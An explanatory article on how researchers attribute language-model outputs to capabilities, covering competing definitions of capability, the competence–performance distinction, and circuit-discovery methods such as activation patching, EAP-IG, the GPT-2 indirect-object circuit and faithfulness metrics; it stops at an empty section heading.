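# Using circuits and latent factors to tell which capabilities a language model used

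## What it means to attribute an output to a capability

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Researchers compare these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and report the share each model gets right. That share doesn't show how a model reached its answers. A model that gives 57 as the sum of 23 and 34 may have added the numbers, recalled the sum from its training text, or guessed. If it gives a wrong sum, it may have no working method for addition, or have one that did not run that time. Attributing an output to a capability means saying which of these things happened.

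Researchers use circuit analysis to find the components inside a network that produced an output, mostly by altering components and observing how the output changes. They use latent-factor models to infer a few underlying abilities from how scores rise and fall together across many models, without examining the networks' internals. Both approaches depend on how researchers define a capability. In the simplest sense, it is something a model can do over a stated range of inputs, but several competing definitions are in use, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

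### The parts of a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A tokenizer cuts the input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. An attention head carries information from one token's position to another's. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) reviews studies that found heads linking verbs to their objects and nouns to their determiners. The MLP block transforms the numbers at each position separately. The numbers that a component outputs on a given input are its activations, which researchers read and alter when they look for circuits.

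After the last layer, the network produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. How much of this apparatus counts as the model is a matter of convention. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, count only the network, the function from a list of tokens to a list of scores. They treat the tokenizer, the prompt and the sampling procedure as background conditions, like the lighting in a room where someone inspects a vase. On this convention, a new prompt may change a model's test score without changing what the model can do.

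Training sets the network's internal parameters, usually in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then trains it further, for a shorter time, on selected examples or on a reward that reflects people's preferences between answers. This turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. Fine-tuning also makes scores harder to interpret, because it may change how often a model does something while leaving its ability to do it intact.

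### Three definitions of a capability

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) objects that researchers settle claims about capabilities informally. For example, one group reports that a model can reason about other people's beliefs, another uses different test questions and reports that it cannot, and there is no agreed definition of a capability for deciding between them. The paper sets out three candidate definitions.

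Their domain definition concerns behaviour. Let f be the model, g a function that carries out the task correctly, and A a set of inputs. The model has capability g over A if f approximates g on A, written f|_A ≈ g. For addition, g would give the correct sum of any two numbers and A might be the integers. The claim covers every input in A, including those nobody has tested, so a benchmark score cannot establish it without further argument, such as a proof that the model's behaviour stays the same within a certain region around each tested input. The definition does not depend on how the model arrives at its answers, so a memorised table of sums would qualify if it covered all of A.

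Under the internal-computations definition, a capability is a function that some part of the network computes. A model can add if it contains a circuit, meaning a subset of its components and connections, that performs addition, even if that circuit is never active. This definition suits people who worry about dangerous capabilities, because fine-tuning or an unusual prompt might later activate a dormant circuit. Applying it requires finding the circuit, however, and Anwar and colleagues acknowledge technical problems with doing so.

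The latent-factor definition comes from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures differences in human ability. Researchers give the same questions to a population of models and extract the unobserved variables that account for most of the variation in their scores. Under this definition, those variables are the capabilities. They are not tied to particular components of any network, and Anwar and colleagues warn that a factor may not correspond to anything a person would recognise as a capability, so naming it may create false beliefs. Because factors account for differences between models, the method also misses any skill that every model in the population has to the same degree.

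A model with a complete addition circuit that never runs can add under the internal-computations definition but not under the domain definition, and its low scores would also place it low on any factor for arithmetic. Anwar and colleagues want a definition that can support claims that a capability is absent from a model, partially present, or robustly present. Absence is especially hard to show from a model's outputs alone, because a model that has failed under every prompt so far may succeed under the next one.

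Anwar and colleagues also give reasons why benchmark scores mislead. A model may fail a question because it lacks the capability or because it did not pick up on what the user wanted. Safety fine-tuning often suppresses a capability that remains in the network. Two benchmarks may draw on the same capability, which evaluators then count twice. And where a capability works unevenly, the score depends on which inputs the benchmark includes. For example, GPT-4's accuracy on a counting task drops sharply when the right answer is an improbable number such as 83 instead of a common one such as 100. They then suggest that circuits, which are more detailed than factors and are based on the network itself, could make it easier to separate capabilities that are robust but rarely applied from those that are "simply not robust". They give this suggestion only half a sentence and offer no experiment to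 support it.

### Two models with the same score

An invented example shows what such a separation would require. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 additions. Let u be the use rate, the share of inputs on which the model applies its capability for addition. Let q be its success when used, the share of correct answers among those inputs. Let g now stand for success otherwise, by guessing, recall or some other route (it is no longer the function g of the domain definition). Then

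Accuracy = u·q + (1 − u)·g

The formula adds the right answers from inputs on which the capability ran to those from inputs on which it did not. If g is zero, a model can score 40% in different ways. Model A applies its capability to 40% of the sums and always gets those right (u = 0.4, q = 1). Model B applies its capability to all of them and gets 40% right (u = 1, q = 0.4). Any other model for which u times q is 0.4 gets the same score. If g is not zero, still more combinations give 40%, such as u = 0.25, q = 1 and g = 0.2. The evaluator therefore can't determine the three unknowns from the measured score alone.

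If a developer finds a prompt that makes the capability run every time, model A's score may rise to 100%. The prompt wouldn't help model B, whose capability already runs every time. If the task were dangerous, a score of 40% would describe B fairly but could badly understate what A might do for someone who found such a prompt.

However, model A's perfect q may mislead. Suppose that 60 of the 100 sums need carrying and A's capability runs only on the other 40. Then q doesn't measure how well the capability handles carrying. Predicting accuracy under full use requires another quantity, r, which is the success rate on the remaining inputs when an experimenter makes the capability run on them. Accuracy under full use is u·q + (1 − u)·r, which for model A could be anywhere from 40% to 100%.

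| Invented model | u | q | Measured accuracy | Accuracy if the capability ran on every sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with a procedure that can carry (r = 1) | 0.4 | 1 | 40% | 100% |
| A, with a procedure that cannot carry (r = 0) | 0.4 | 1 | 40% | 40% |
| B | 1 | 0.4 | 40% | 40% |

A closer look at the answers may not help either. Suppose model B adds each column of digits but drops every carry, so that 27 + 35 comes out as 52. It will get the 40 easy sums right and the 60 harder ones wrong. Suppose model A has a complete procedure for addition, but uses it only on the easy sums and drops carries on the rest. The two models will give the same answers to all 100 questions, including the same wrong ones. To tell them apart, an evaluator must either change the conditions until A's full procedure runs on a harder sum, or look inside the models.

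Asking each question many times would show whether a model's failures are fixed or random, but not whether the capability ran. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how models acquire reasoning through reinforcement learning, defines capability question by question. A question is feasible for a model if the probability of a correct solution exceeds some margin δ, meant to exclude lucky guesses, and it belongs to the null set if that probability is negligible. For models A and B as just described, 40 questions would be feasible and 60 would fall in the null set. If A's capability instead ran at random, on four attempts in ten whatever the sum, every question would be feasible, with a 0.4 probability of a correct solution. The same would be true of a model B whose faulty procedure slipped at random.

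The formula also assumes that a network either uses a capability or doesn't, but in real networks use may be a matter of degree. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) discusses experiments on small transformers that learned modular addition, in which sums wrap round after reaching a fixed number, as on a clock face. Nanda and colleagues found that such a network can form a general circuit for the task while memorised answers from earlier in training still interfere with it. The network does worse on new sums until later training removes the memorised answers. Zhong and colleagues found that even a fully trained network may run several algorithms for the task at once. During the interference, the general circuit contributes to the output but doesn't fully determine it. A researcher who wants a value for u must choose how large a contribution counts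 as use, and that choice also affects q.

### Competence and performance

Psychologists had a version of this problem before language models existed. In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's use of it on a given occasion. A native speaker of English who says "swimmed" by accident still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone (2020) argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that people who compare machines with humans should make the same distinction. His method, which comes from research on infants and animals, is to remove the constraint that might be hiding the competence and then test again.

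Removing a constraint on performance can give evidence for or against an underlying competence. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. This suggests that poor control of their hands had hidden what they knew. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, and since their vocal tract might be the reason, researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar, even though he didn't have to speak, which strengthened the case for a missing competence. Asking how model A would do if its capability ran on the harder sums follows the same logic.

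Millière and Rathkopf restate the distinction between performance and competence without relying on the idea of knowledge, which critics might refuse to apply to a machine. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task. Competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They complain that researchers apply the distinction to language models almost entirely in one direction, allowing that a success may be a trick but treating a failure as proof that the model lacks the competence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the point with a case from Kouwenhoven and colleagues. A pre-trained model may be unable to answer a question about a character's false belief in the required format, but the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers may still show the relevant competence.

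Several things can depress performance in this way, including the form of the question. Hu and Frank asked models which of two sentences was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They also compared the probabilities that the models gave to the two sentences, without asking a question. The probabilities often showed better grammar than the answers did. The amount of computation can also matter. Geiping and colleagues built a model that can refine its internal state over a variable number of steps before it answers. In one example, the model had to identify what was too big for a set of jars. After a few steps its top answer was "jars", and after more steps it was the right answer, "glow sticks". Interference of the kind seen in modular addition can also depress performance.

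These causes do not all act on the same term of the formula. An awkward question may not trigger the model's grasp of grammar, which lowers u. If the model has too few steps, it starts a procedure but doesn't finish it, which lowers q. Interference doesn't fit either term well. So a researcher who establishes that a failure was "only performance" has shown that better conditions would raise the score, but not yet that the model resembles A more than B.

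The main objection to the distinction is that somebody has to decide which conditions are ideal. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or surpassed average human performance on puzzles that ask for the letter string that completes a pattern. Lewis and Mitchell reshuffled the alphabet, saw performance fall, and concluded that the models had no general competence in analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the reshuffled puzzles require counting along the alphabet, which models do badly and which is a separate ability from analogy. The scores are consistent with both explanations. If defenders of a competence can always blame another outside factor, no failure can count as evidence against it. Firestone himself grants that the distinction's theoretical status is still disputed.

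Millière and Rathkopf answer causally that a failure is external to the competence if its cause lies in parts of the system that play no role in success. This test is reasonable, but nobody can apply it from the scores alone. They conclude that looking inside the model is the most direct way to find out whether a failure is external. They also caution that researchers can sometimes decode a circuit from a network even though the circuit contributes little to what the network does.

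An attempt to remove a constraint on a model may instead teach it a new capability. Image-recognition networks tend to classify a cat with the skin texture of an elephant as an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues trained such networks on pictures in which texture did not help identify the object, and the networks then relied on shape. Firestone took this to show that they could already use shape but had not needed to. But the new training may equally have taught them to use it. Anwar and colleagues raise this problem for language models, which learn so quickly from prompts and fine-tuning that it is often unclear whether an intervention revealed a capability or created one. A jump in model A's score after fine-tuning would therefore be weaker evidence of a dormant capability than it seems.

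### Success if the model tried

Harding and Sharadin's analysis separates use from success. They adapt an old idea from the philosophy of human ability, that a person can do something if she would do it were she to try. In their version, a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, its output is reliably correct across queries whenever the best explanation of the output is that it was directed at the task. They call being directed at the task "trying" for short and claim nothing about intentions.

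One proposed test of whether a model is trying to add is to change the input. If the model is trying to add 23 and 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the plus sign. Suppose instead that the user has told the model to output 57 whatever the question. Its answer is the correct sum, but it does not count as an attempt at addition because the model will still output 57 after 23 becomes 24.

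An evaluation of this kind generates many queries, runs them under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that were not attempts, and checks whether the rest are reliably correct. The share of outputs kept corresponds to u, and the share of those that are correct corresponds to q. If the test correctly identifies attempts, model A passes and model B fails.

Discarding the other outputs matters because g is often far from zero. McCoy and colleagues studied BERT, an early language model, on the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another. Much of its high score came from simple rules of thumb, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premise, and its performance fell on examples designed to make those rules fail. Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a well-known set of questions about cause and effect. A right answer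 was not good evidence of the capability the benchmark was supposed to measure in either case.

Harding and Sharadin also sort familiar techniques by which term they affect. Worked examples in the prompt can get a model to attempt the intended task rather than another. Step-by-step reasoning does not change how often the model attempts the task, but it raises the chance that an attempt succeeds. Fine-tuning for harmlessness makes the model attempt harmful tasks less often, but mostly does not change its chance of success when it does attempt them. They support this last claim by noting that such fine-tuning updates the parameters far fewer times than the earlier training, that a little more fine-tuning undoes it, and that clever prompts get around it. This evidence is indirect, and they do not measure the two terms separately.

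The analysis misses the same kind of case as q. Harding and Sharadin advise caution about a model that tries only on a narrow range of queries, and the hypothetical model A, which runs its full procedure only on easy sums, is such a model. Their test of changed inputs would not identify it. When A drops the carries on a harder sum, its answer still changes with the numbers and not with the wording, so the evaluator would record a failed attempt at addition and classify A with B. An evaluator could catch the shortcut by predicting its particular wrong answers, but only if they already suspected it. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour does not settle which explanation is best, and that researchers may have to intervene on the model's internal processes.

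A well-known objection to analyses of this kind concerns someone who is unable to try. Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer raised it about humans in the 1960s, and Harding and Sharadin construct the equivalent for models. In their example, a model has been fine-tuned so thoroughly that it never attempts to produce hate speech under any prompt. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say that the fine-tuning had removed the ability. In the formula, u is zero and q is undefined because there are no attempts to average over.

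Harding and Sharadin can repair the analysis by requiring that some route to the result be practically available to the model, and they measure availability by the probability that the model produces the relevant outputs. With that amendment, the fine-tuned model lacks the ability. On the internal-computations definition it may still have it, since the circuit may have survived. Which verdict is more useful depends on a person's access to the model. Someone who can only send prompts will never get hate speech out of it, but someone who holds the parameters can fine-tune it again or alter its activations directly, so they need to know whether the circuit survived.

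## Finding the circuit for a task by intervening on the model

To check whether a circuit is still present after fine-tuning, researchers first have to know which circuit to look for. They find it by altering the activations in one part of the network after another and noting which changes affect the answer. The parts whose changes affect the answer form a small set of components and connections that may be enough for the task.

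### The procedure

Researchers first describe the network as a graph, usually with the attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes. An edge runs from each node to every later one, because a component's input is the sum of the earlier components' outputs. Most early circuit studies used GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 120 million parameters. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, counted 32,491 edges in its graph.

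The researcher then chooses a narrow task that the model does reliably. In subject–verb agreement, for example, the model should continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are", not "is". The researcher pairs each clean input with a corrupted one that has the same form but a different right answer, such as "The key on the cabinet".

The choice of corrupted input largely determines what the researcher will find. A component that has the same activation on both inputs will show no effect. If the inputs differ only in whether a noun is singular or plural, the circuit will include the components that separate singular from plural, but not those that make the model expect a verb. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for these methods, gives the example of a task in which the model must supply a person's name. If the corrupted input swaps in a random name, the task becomes preferring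 the right name to a random one, rather than simply producing the right name.

Researchers also need a metric for how strongly the output favours the clean answer. The usual one is the logit of the clean answer minus the logit of the wrong answer, where a logit is the score that the network gives to a token. If "are" has a logit of 12 and "is" has a logit of 9, the difference is 3 and "are" is about 20 times as probable (e³ ≈ 20). A negative difference means that the wrong word is more probable.

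To patch an edge, the researcher runs the model on the clean input but replaces the activation along that edge with its value from the corrupted run. The edge's score is the average fall in the metric over many pairs. Some researchers ablate instead, setting the activation to zero or to its average over a reference set. Setting it to zero is risky because later components may never receive a zero in normal operation, so the model can perform badly even if the edge was unimportant.

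The researcher keeps the edges whose scores exceed a threshold and tests them together. The model runs on clean inputs again, but now every edge outside the circuit carries its corrupted value. The input to a node v becomes

input to v = Σ [i_e · z_u + (1 − i_e) · z′_u]

The sum covers every edge e that runs from an earlier node u to v. Here z_u is the output of u in the current run, z′_u is its output on the corrupted input, and i_e is 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 otherwise. If the metric stays close to its normal value even though most of the network carries information from the corrupted input, the circuit is enough for the task.

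### Estimating patches with gradients

Patching every edge of GPT-2 small on a thousand pairs would take over 32 million runs, and larger models have more edges and slower runs. Researchers therefore estimate the effect of most patches from gradients. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an activation changes slightly. A single backward pass computes the gradients for all components. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the gradient on the clean input by the difference between the corrupted and clean activations.

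This estimate fails where the output has levelled off. Suppose the metric equals an activation up to 1 and stays at 1 above that. The activation is 3 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching would lower the metric from 1 to 0, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov's remedy was to take gradients at several points between the two inputs. Their method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), scores the edge from u to v as

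score = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)) / ∂z_v

As before, z_u and z′_u are the clean and corrupted outputs of u. Without a subscript, z and z′ are the lists of numbers that the network first makes from the tokens of the clean and corrupted inputs. The expression z′ + (k/m)(z − z′) blends the two inputs, moving towards the clean one as k rises from 1 to m. L is the loss, here the metric multiplied by −1, and ∂L/∂z_v is its gradient with respect to the input of v. The formula averages this gradient over the m blends and multiplies the average by the change that a patch would make.

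In the invented case, if m = 5 and the activation moves evenly between its two values, its values at the five blends are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient of the loss is −1 at the first point and zero at the rest, so it averages −0.2. Multiplying this by 0 − 3 gives an estimate of 0.6. The loss actually rises by 1, so the estimate is rough, but the edge no longer looks irrelevant.

Hanna and colleagues also used five steps. They compared EAP-IG, plain EAP and exact patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. For subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits reproduced none of the model's behaviour until they included 1,000 edges, partly because EAP missed an essential edge from the input to the first MLP block, which EAP-IG found. But on a task about people's names, exact patching produced clearly better circuits than either EAP or EAP-IG when the metric was a difference of logits. *Locate, Steer,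 and Improve*, a survey (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), accordingly treats gradients as a quick way to rank candidates before testing them by intervention.

### Normalised faithfulness

Faithfulness measures how much of the model's behaviour remains when only the circuit is left intact. Because metrics have different ranges, researchers often normalise it:

faithfulness = (circuit − corrupted) / (full − corrupted)

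Each term is a value of the metric. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.0 on clean inputs and −3.0 on corrupted inputs, which reverse the right answer. The difference is 2.1 when everything outside the circuit is corrupted. Faithfulness is then (2.1 + 3.0) / (3.0 + 3.0) = 5.1 / 6.0 = 0.85. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model on this metric, and 0 means it does no better than the full model does on corrupted inputs.

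Hanna and colleagues aimed for a score of at least 0.85 with 1–2% of the edges. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same threshold to models of three to four billion parameters. But the score depends on the baseline, so scores from studies that corrupt their inputs differently are not directly comparable. If the corrupted inputs had left the two answers equally likely, the corrupted value would be 0 and a circuit value of 2.1 would give a score of only 0.70.

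Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit matches the model, including the model's mistakes, so it also differs from accuracy. A circuit could be perfectly faithful to a model that often fails.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-known circuit, which predates these gradient methods, comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper studies how GPT-2 small finishes sentences that name two people and then have one of them give something to the other. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Over 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

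They removed heads by mean ablation, replacing each head's activation with its average over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. This kept the grammar and removed the information about which name was repeated. They then worked backwards from the output with path patching, which changes a head's influence only along chosen paths. This let them measure a head's direct effect on a later component, excluding effects that pass through other heads.

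The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups. In the table, a head "attends to" a word when it draws information from that word's position.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word |
| Induction heads | 4 | Use that copied information to signal that "John" is repeated, and where |
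| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John", the subject (S) |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score in the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over when the name movers are knocked out |

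Further experiments supported these roles. When Wang and colleagues simulated a name mover attending fully to a given name, that name was among its five highest-scoring outputs over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. They also tested the S-inhibition heads, which carry information about the identity and position of the repeated name. Reversing both signals by patching in outputs from altered sentences moved the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred "John". Reversing only the position gave −0.99, and reversing only the identity gave 1.77.

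Unexpectedly, knocking out all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads took over. A small effect after ablation is therefore weak evidence that the model was not using a component. The result also means that a network can contain parts that can do a job but contribute little to it in normal operation, although a backup for one step is much less than a whole unused capability.

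Wang and colleagues set three tests for the circuit as a whole. One is faithfulness, which requires the circuit's average logit difference, F(C), to be close to the model's, F(M). F(C) was 0.46 lower than the model's 3.56, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's value. This percentage is the simple ratio F(C)/F(M), without the corrupted baseline that is subtracted in the normalised score defined above.

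A complete circuit contains everything the model uses for the task. If a model runs two identical routes in parallel, a circuit with only one of them is faithful but incomplete. To test for completeness, Wang and colleagues removed the same set of heads K from both the circuit and the model, then compared their performance. For a complete circuit, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every K. They couldn't try every K because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. The gap was small when they removed random sets or whole groups of heads, but a search for sets that produced large gaps found some as large as 3.09, so the circuit failed the hardest test.

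The minimality test checks whether every head in the circuit is needed. For each head, Wang and colleagues looked for a set of other heads they could remove first so that removing this head would then change the result. All 26 heads passed, although some accounted for only about 1% of the original logit difference.

A simpler circuit of 13 heads came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit. But it left out the backup and negative heads, and random knockouts easily showed that it was incomplete, so choosing by faithfulness alone would have favoured the poorer explanation. Even the larger circuit explains only the attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks in place, and the model could not do the task when they knocked out every MLP block after the first.

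### Persistence over training and model size

The findings on GPT-2 small would be of little use elsewhere if each model, or each stage of training, had its own circuit. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tested whether circuits vary in this way in Pythia, a family of models with saved copies from many points in training. The study used EAP-IG to find circuits for four simple tasks in models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, over 300 billion tokens of training.

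Individual heads often changed their roles. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped abruptly at 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model's performance held steady. To test whether the model had also changed how it solved the task, Tigges and colleagues used path patching to measure how much each main step of the indirect-object circuit contributed. The contributions generally stayed above 50% once the circuit had formed, and above 70% for the final step.

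The same steps appeared in the larger models, with some differences. For example, the 160-million-parameter model had no duplicate token heads. Heads that lower the score of repeated names helped the Pythia models by suppressing the wrong name, but in GPT-2 small they suppressed the right one. Circuit size also tended to increase with model size, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task.

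A researcher therefore can't tell whether a capability survived further training just by checking whether the same heads still do the same work, because different heads may now carry out the same steps. The study covers only pre-training, so it doesn't show what happens when fine-tuning suppresses a behaviour. Tigges and colleagues also warn that the steps may be less stable for harder tasks, which can be solved in more ways.

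### Methods and benchmarks since 2025

Researchers long judged new methods on their own choice of tasks and measures. Mueller and colleagues built a common test with four tasks: indirect objects, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. Their models ranged from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1, which has 8 billion parameters. Instead of scoring one circuit, they measure normalised faithfulness f at many sizes k, where k is the share of edges that the circuit keeps. They then compute two areas:

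CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that favour the right answer. The circuit–model distance (CMD) increases with any departure from the full model and is 0 for a perfect match.

EAP-IG did best on average. For Llama-3.1, its CMD was 0.01 on indirect objects but 0.22 on the harder science questions, where random circuits scored 0.74. Exact patching did not always do better, perhaps because the compute it needs limited it to fewer examples, and because the effect of patching one edge does not reliably predict the effect of patching many together. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model with a known circuit. On that model, plain EAP with mean ablation identified the true edges better than the version of EAP-IG that led on faithfulness, so a method whose circuits reproduce behaviour well may still be worse at finding the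 parts responsible.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes eight new methods entered in a public competition on this benchmark. Averaging the scores of four methods raised CPR on indirect objects in GPT-2 small to 2.43, from 1.85 for EAP-IG. Values above 1 mean that the circuits, averaged over sizes, favored the right answer more strongly than the full model did. This can happen when a circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer, which improves its performance on the task but makes it a less accurate account of the model.

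Another team noticed that some edges helped on some samples and hurt on others, and filtered out these inconsistent edges. The resulting circuits matched the model closely on several tasks. But if a capability runs on only some inputs, the filter may remove the edges a researcher needs to find.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error in plain gradient estimates of a patch's effect to the way later layers respond to the patch. If δ is the change in an activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric, the main error is ½δᵀHδ. They divide the size of this term by the size of the gradient estimate to get a reliability score, where a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. Correcting for the term in five small steps reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1. In their tests, integrated gradients would have needed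 about 25 days on one GPU per task at that scale.

*MechRL* (2026) replaces the fixed search with a program that learns which edges to remove. After training on twelve behaviours in GPT-2 small, the program found a faithful circuit for a behaviour it had not seen. *CircuitKIT* (2026) collects 13 discovery algorithms and reports several checks on each circuit, because the choice of ablation can reverse the ranking of methods. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that this choice can also change which circuit a method returns.

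Corrupted inputs are easy to make by swapping a name in a template, but *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that matched pairs are much harder to build for natural text or behaviour that takes several steps. The choice of tasks is also a limitation, because Arad and colleagues included only combinations of model and task with at least 75% accuracy. This is sensible for finding out how a model succeeds, but it leaves out most cases in which a model applies a capability and often fails.

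### What a circuit says about a single input

Most of these methods score each edge on every example and then average the scores. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) showed that averaging can hide differences in mechanism between examples. They mixed addition problems with a task in which Llama-3.1 had to recall which object was in which box. The circuit for addition scored −0.17 on the box task, and the circuit for the box task scored 0.12 on addition, so the two tasks appeared to use different mechanisms. Yet a single circuit found from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. It shared 15% of its edges with only the addition circuit and 55% with only the box circuit.

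Rai and colleagues then varied the wording, complexity or subject matter within single tasks. Each variant's circuit remained faithful on the other variant in only 43 of the 136 pairs they compared across three models. In another 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, which could mean that one mechanism includes the other or that the two partly overlap. They propose grouping examples by their individual edge scores before looking for circuits, but they treat the groups as hypotheses about different mechanisms.

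A faithful circuit therefore supports a claim about the model's average behavior on a chosen set of inputs, with a chosen corruption and metric. An average faithfulness of 0.85 over 100 pairs could come from 0.85 on every pair, or from 1 on 85 pairs and 0 on the other 15.

The same problem affects model A from the earlier example, which has a complete procedure for addition but uses it only on easy sums and drops the carries on the rest. A search over all 100 sums could return one circuit with edges from both procedures. That circuit could be highly faithful, reproducing the model's wrong answers as well as its right ones, but its faithfulness score would not show which procedure the model used on 27 + 35.

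## Testing whether the circuit found is the right one

A high faithfulness score means that a circuit can reproduce the model's behaviour, but a second circuit made of different parts might reproduce it equally well. This can happen even when there are only two components.

### When either of two components is enough

Suppose a network's output fires if component A or component B fires, and both fire on a given input. (A and B here are not the two models from the earlier example.) The table shows the result of every possible removal, both for this network and, for comparison, for one whose output needs both components.

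| Components left intact | Output fires if either is enough | Output fires if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Yes | Yes |
| A only | Yes | No |
| B only | Yes | No |
| Neither | No | No |

In the A-or-B network, a researcher who ablates one component at a time sees no effect and may conclude that neither matters. A researcher who removes both and then restores one at a time finds that either is enough by itself. Both ran their experiments correctly. The network has two minimal circuits, A alone and B alone, and both are perfectly faithful. Since A and B are interchangeable in the table, further ablations cannot show which one the network used.

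*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in sorting claims about a network's internals by the evidence they need. To claim an association, a researcher only has to observe that a component's activation correlates with a certain output. To claim an effect, the researcher must change the component and observe a change in the output, averaged over a set of prompts. A counterfactual claim is that the output on one particular input would have been different without the component. Patching normally gives evidence of an effect, but researchers often describe the result as "the mechanism" for a behaviour, which implies that the component was necessary and that no other could have produced the behaviour.

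For a set of components S and an input x₀, Joshi and colleagues write necessity as

y with S set to 0 (x₀) ≠ y(x₀)

where y is the output. Neither A nor B meets this condition, although removing both stops the output. They recommend testing in both directions, by removing components from a working run and by restoring them to a corrupted one. In the A-or-B network only restoration reveals the two components, and in the network that needs both, only removal does.

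They also consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable in current practice. That seems too strong for the simplest cases, because a researcher can rerun a network on the same input with one activation changed. Deciding what "without S" means is harder, because the researcher must choose which value replaces the activation and whether later components may react to the change.

### Faithfulness scores and the choice of ablation

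The replacement value alone can change a circuit's score a great deal. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues had found to recover 87% of the model's logit difference. They list six choices that a researcher makes in such a test:

- how finely to divide the network
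- whether to alter nodes or edges
- what value to put in
- at which token positions to put it
- whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it
- whether to alter the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the indirect-object circuit's scores substantially. Ablating at every token position, rather than only at the positions the circuit specifies, lowered them. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. The combination closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, which keeps particular edges at particular positions, had a median score well above 100%.

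A circuit's score also depends on the order of the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first, then took the circuit's average as a percentage of the full model's. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100%. Taking a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues also got much higher scores on the real data when they took the percentages first.

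Scores for individual sentences varied widely under any one method, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but unfaithful on many individual sentences.

Part of the disagreement arises because what the circuit has to do depends on the ablation. If a researcher replaces activations outside the circuit with zeros, the circuit must include whatever makes the model predict a name at all. If the researcher uses averages over similar sentences instead, those averages still carry the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Neither ablation is correct in general, so a faithfulness score means little unless the researcher also states the ablation.

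### Many circuits in one small network

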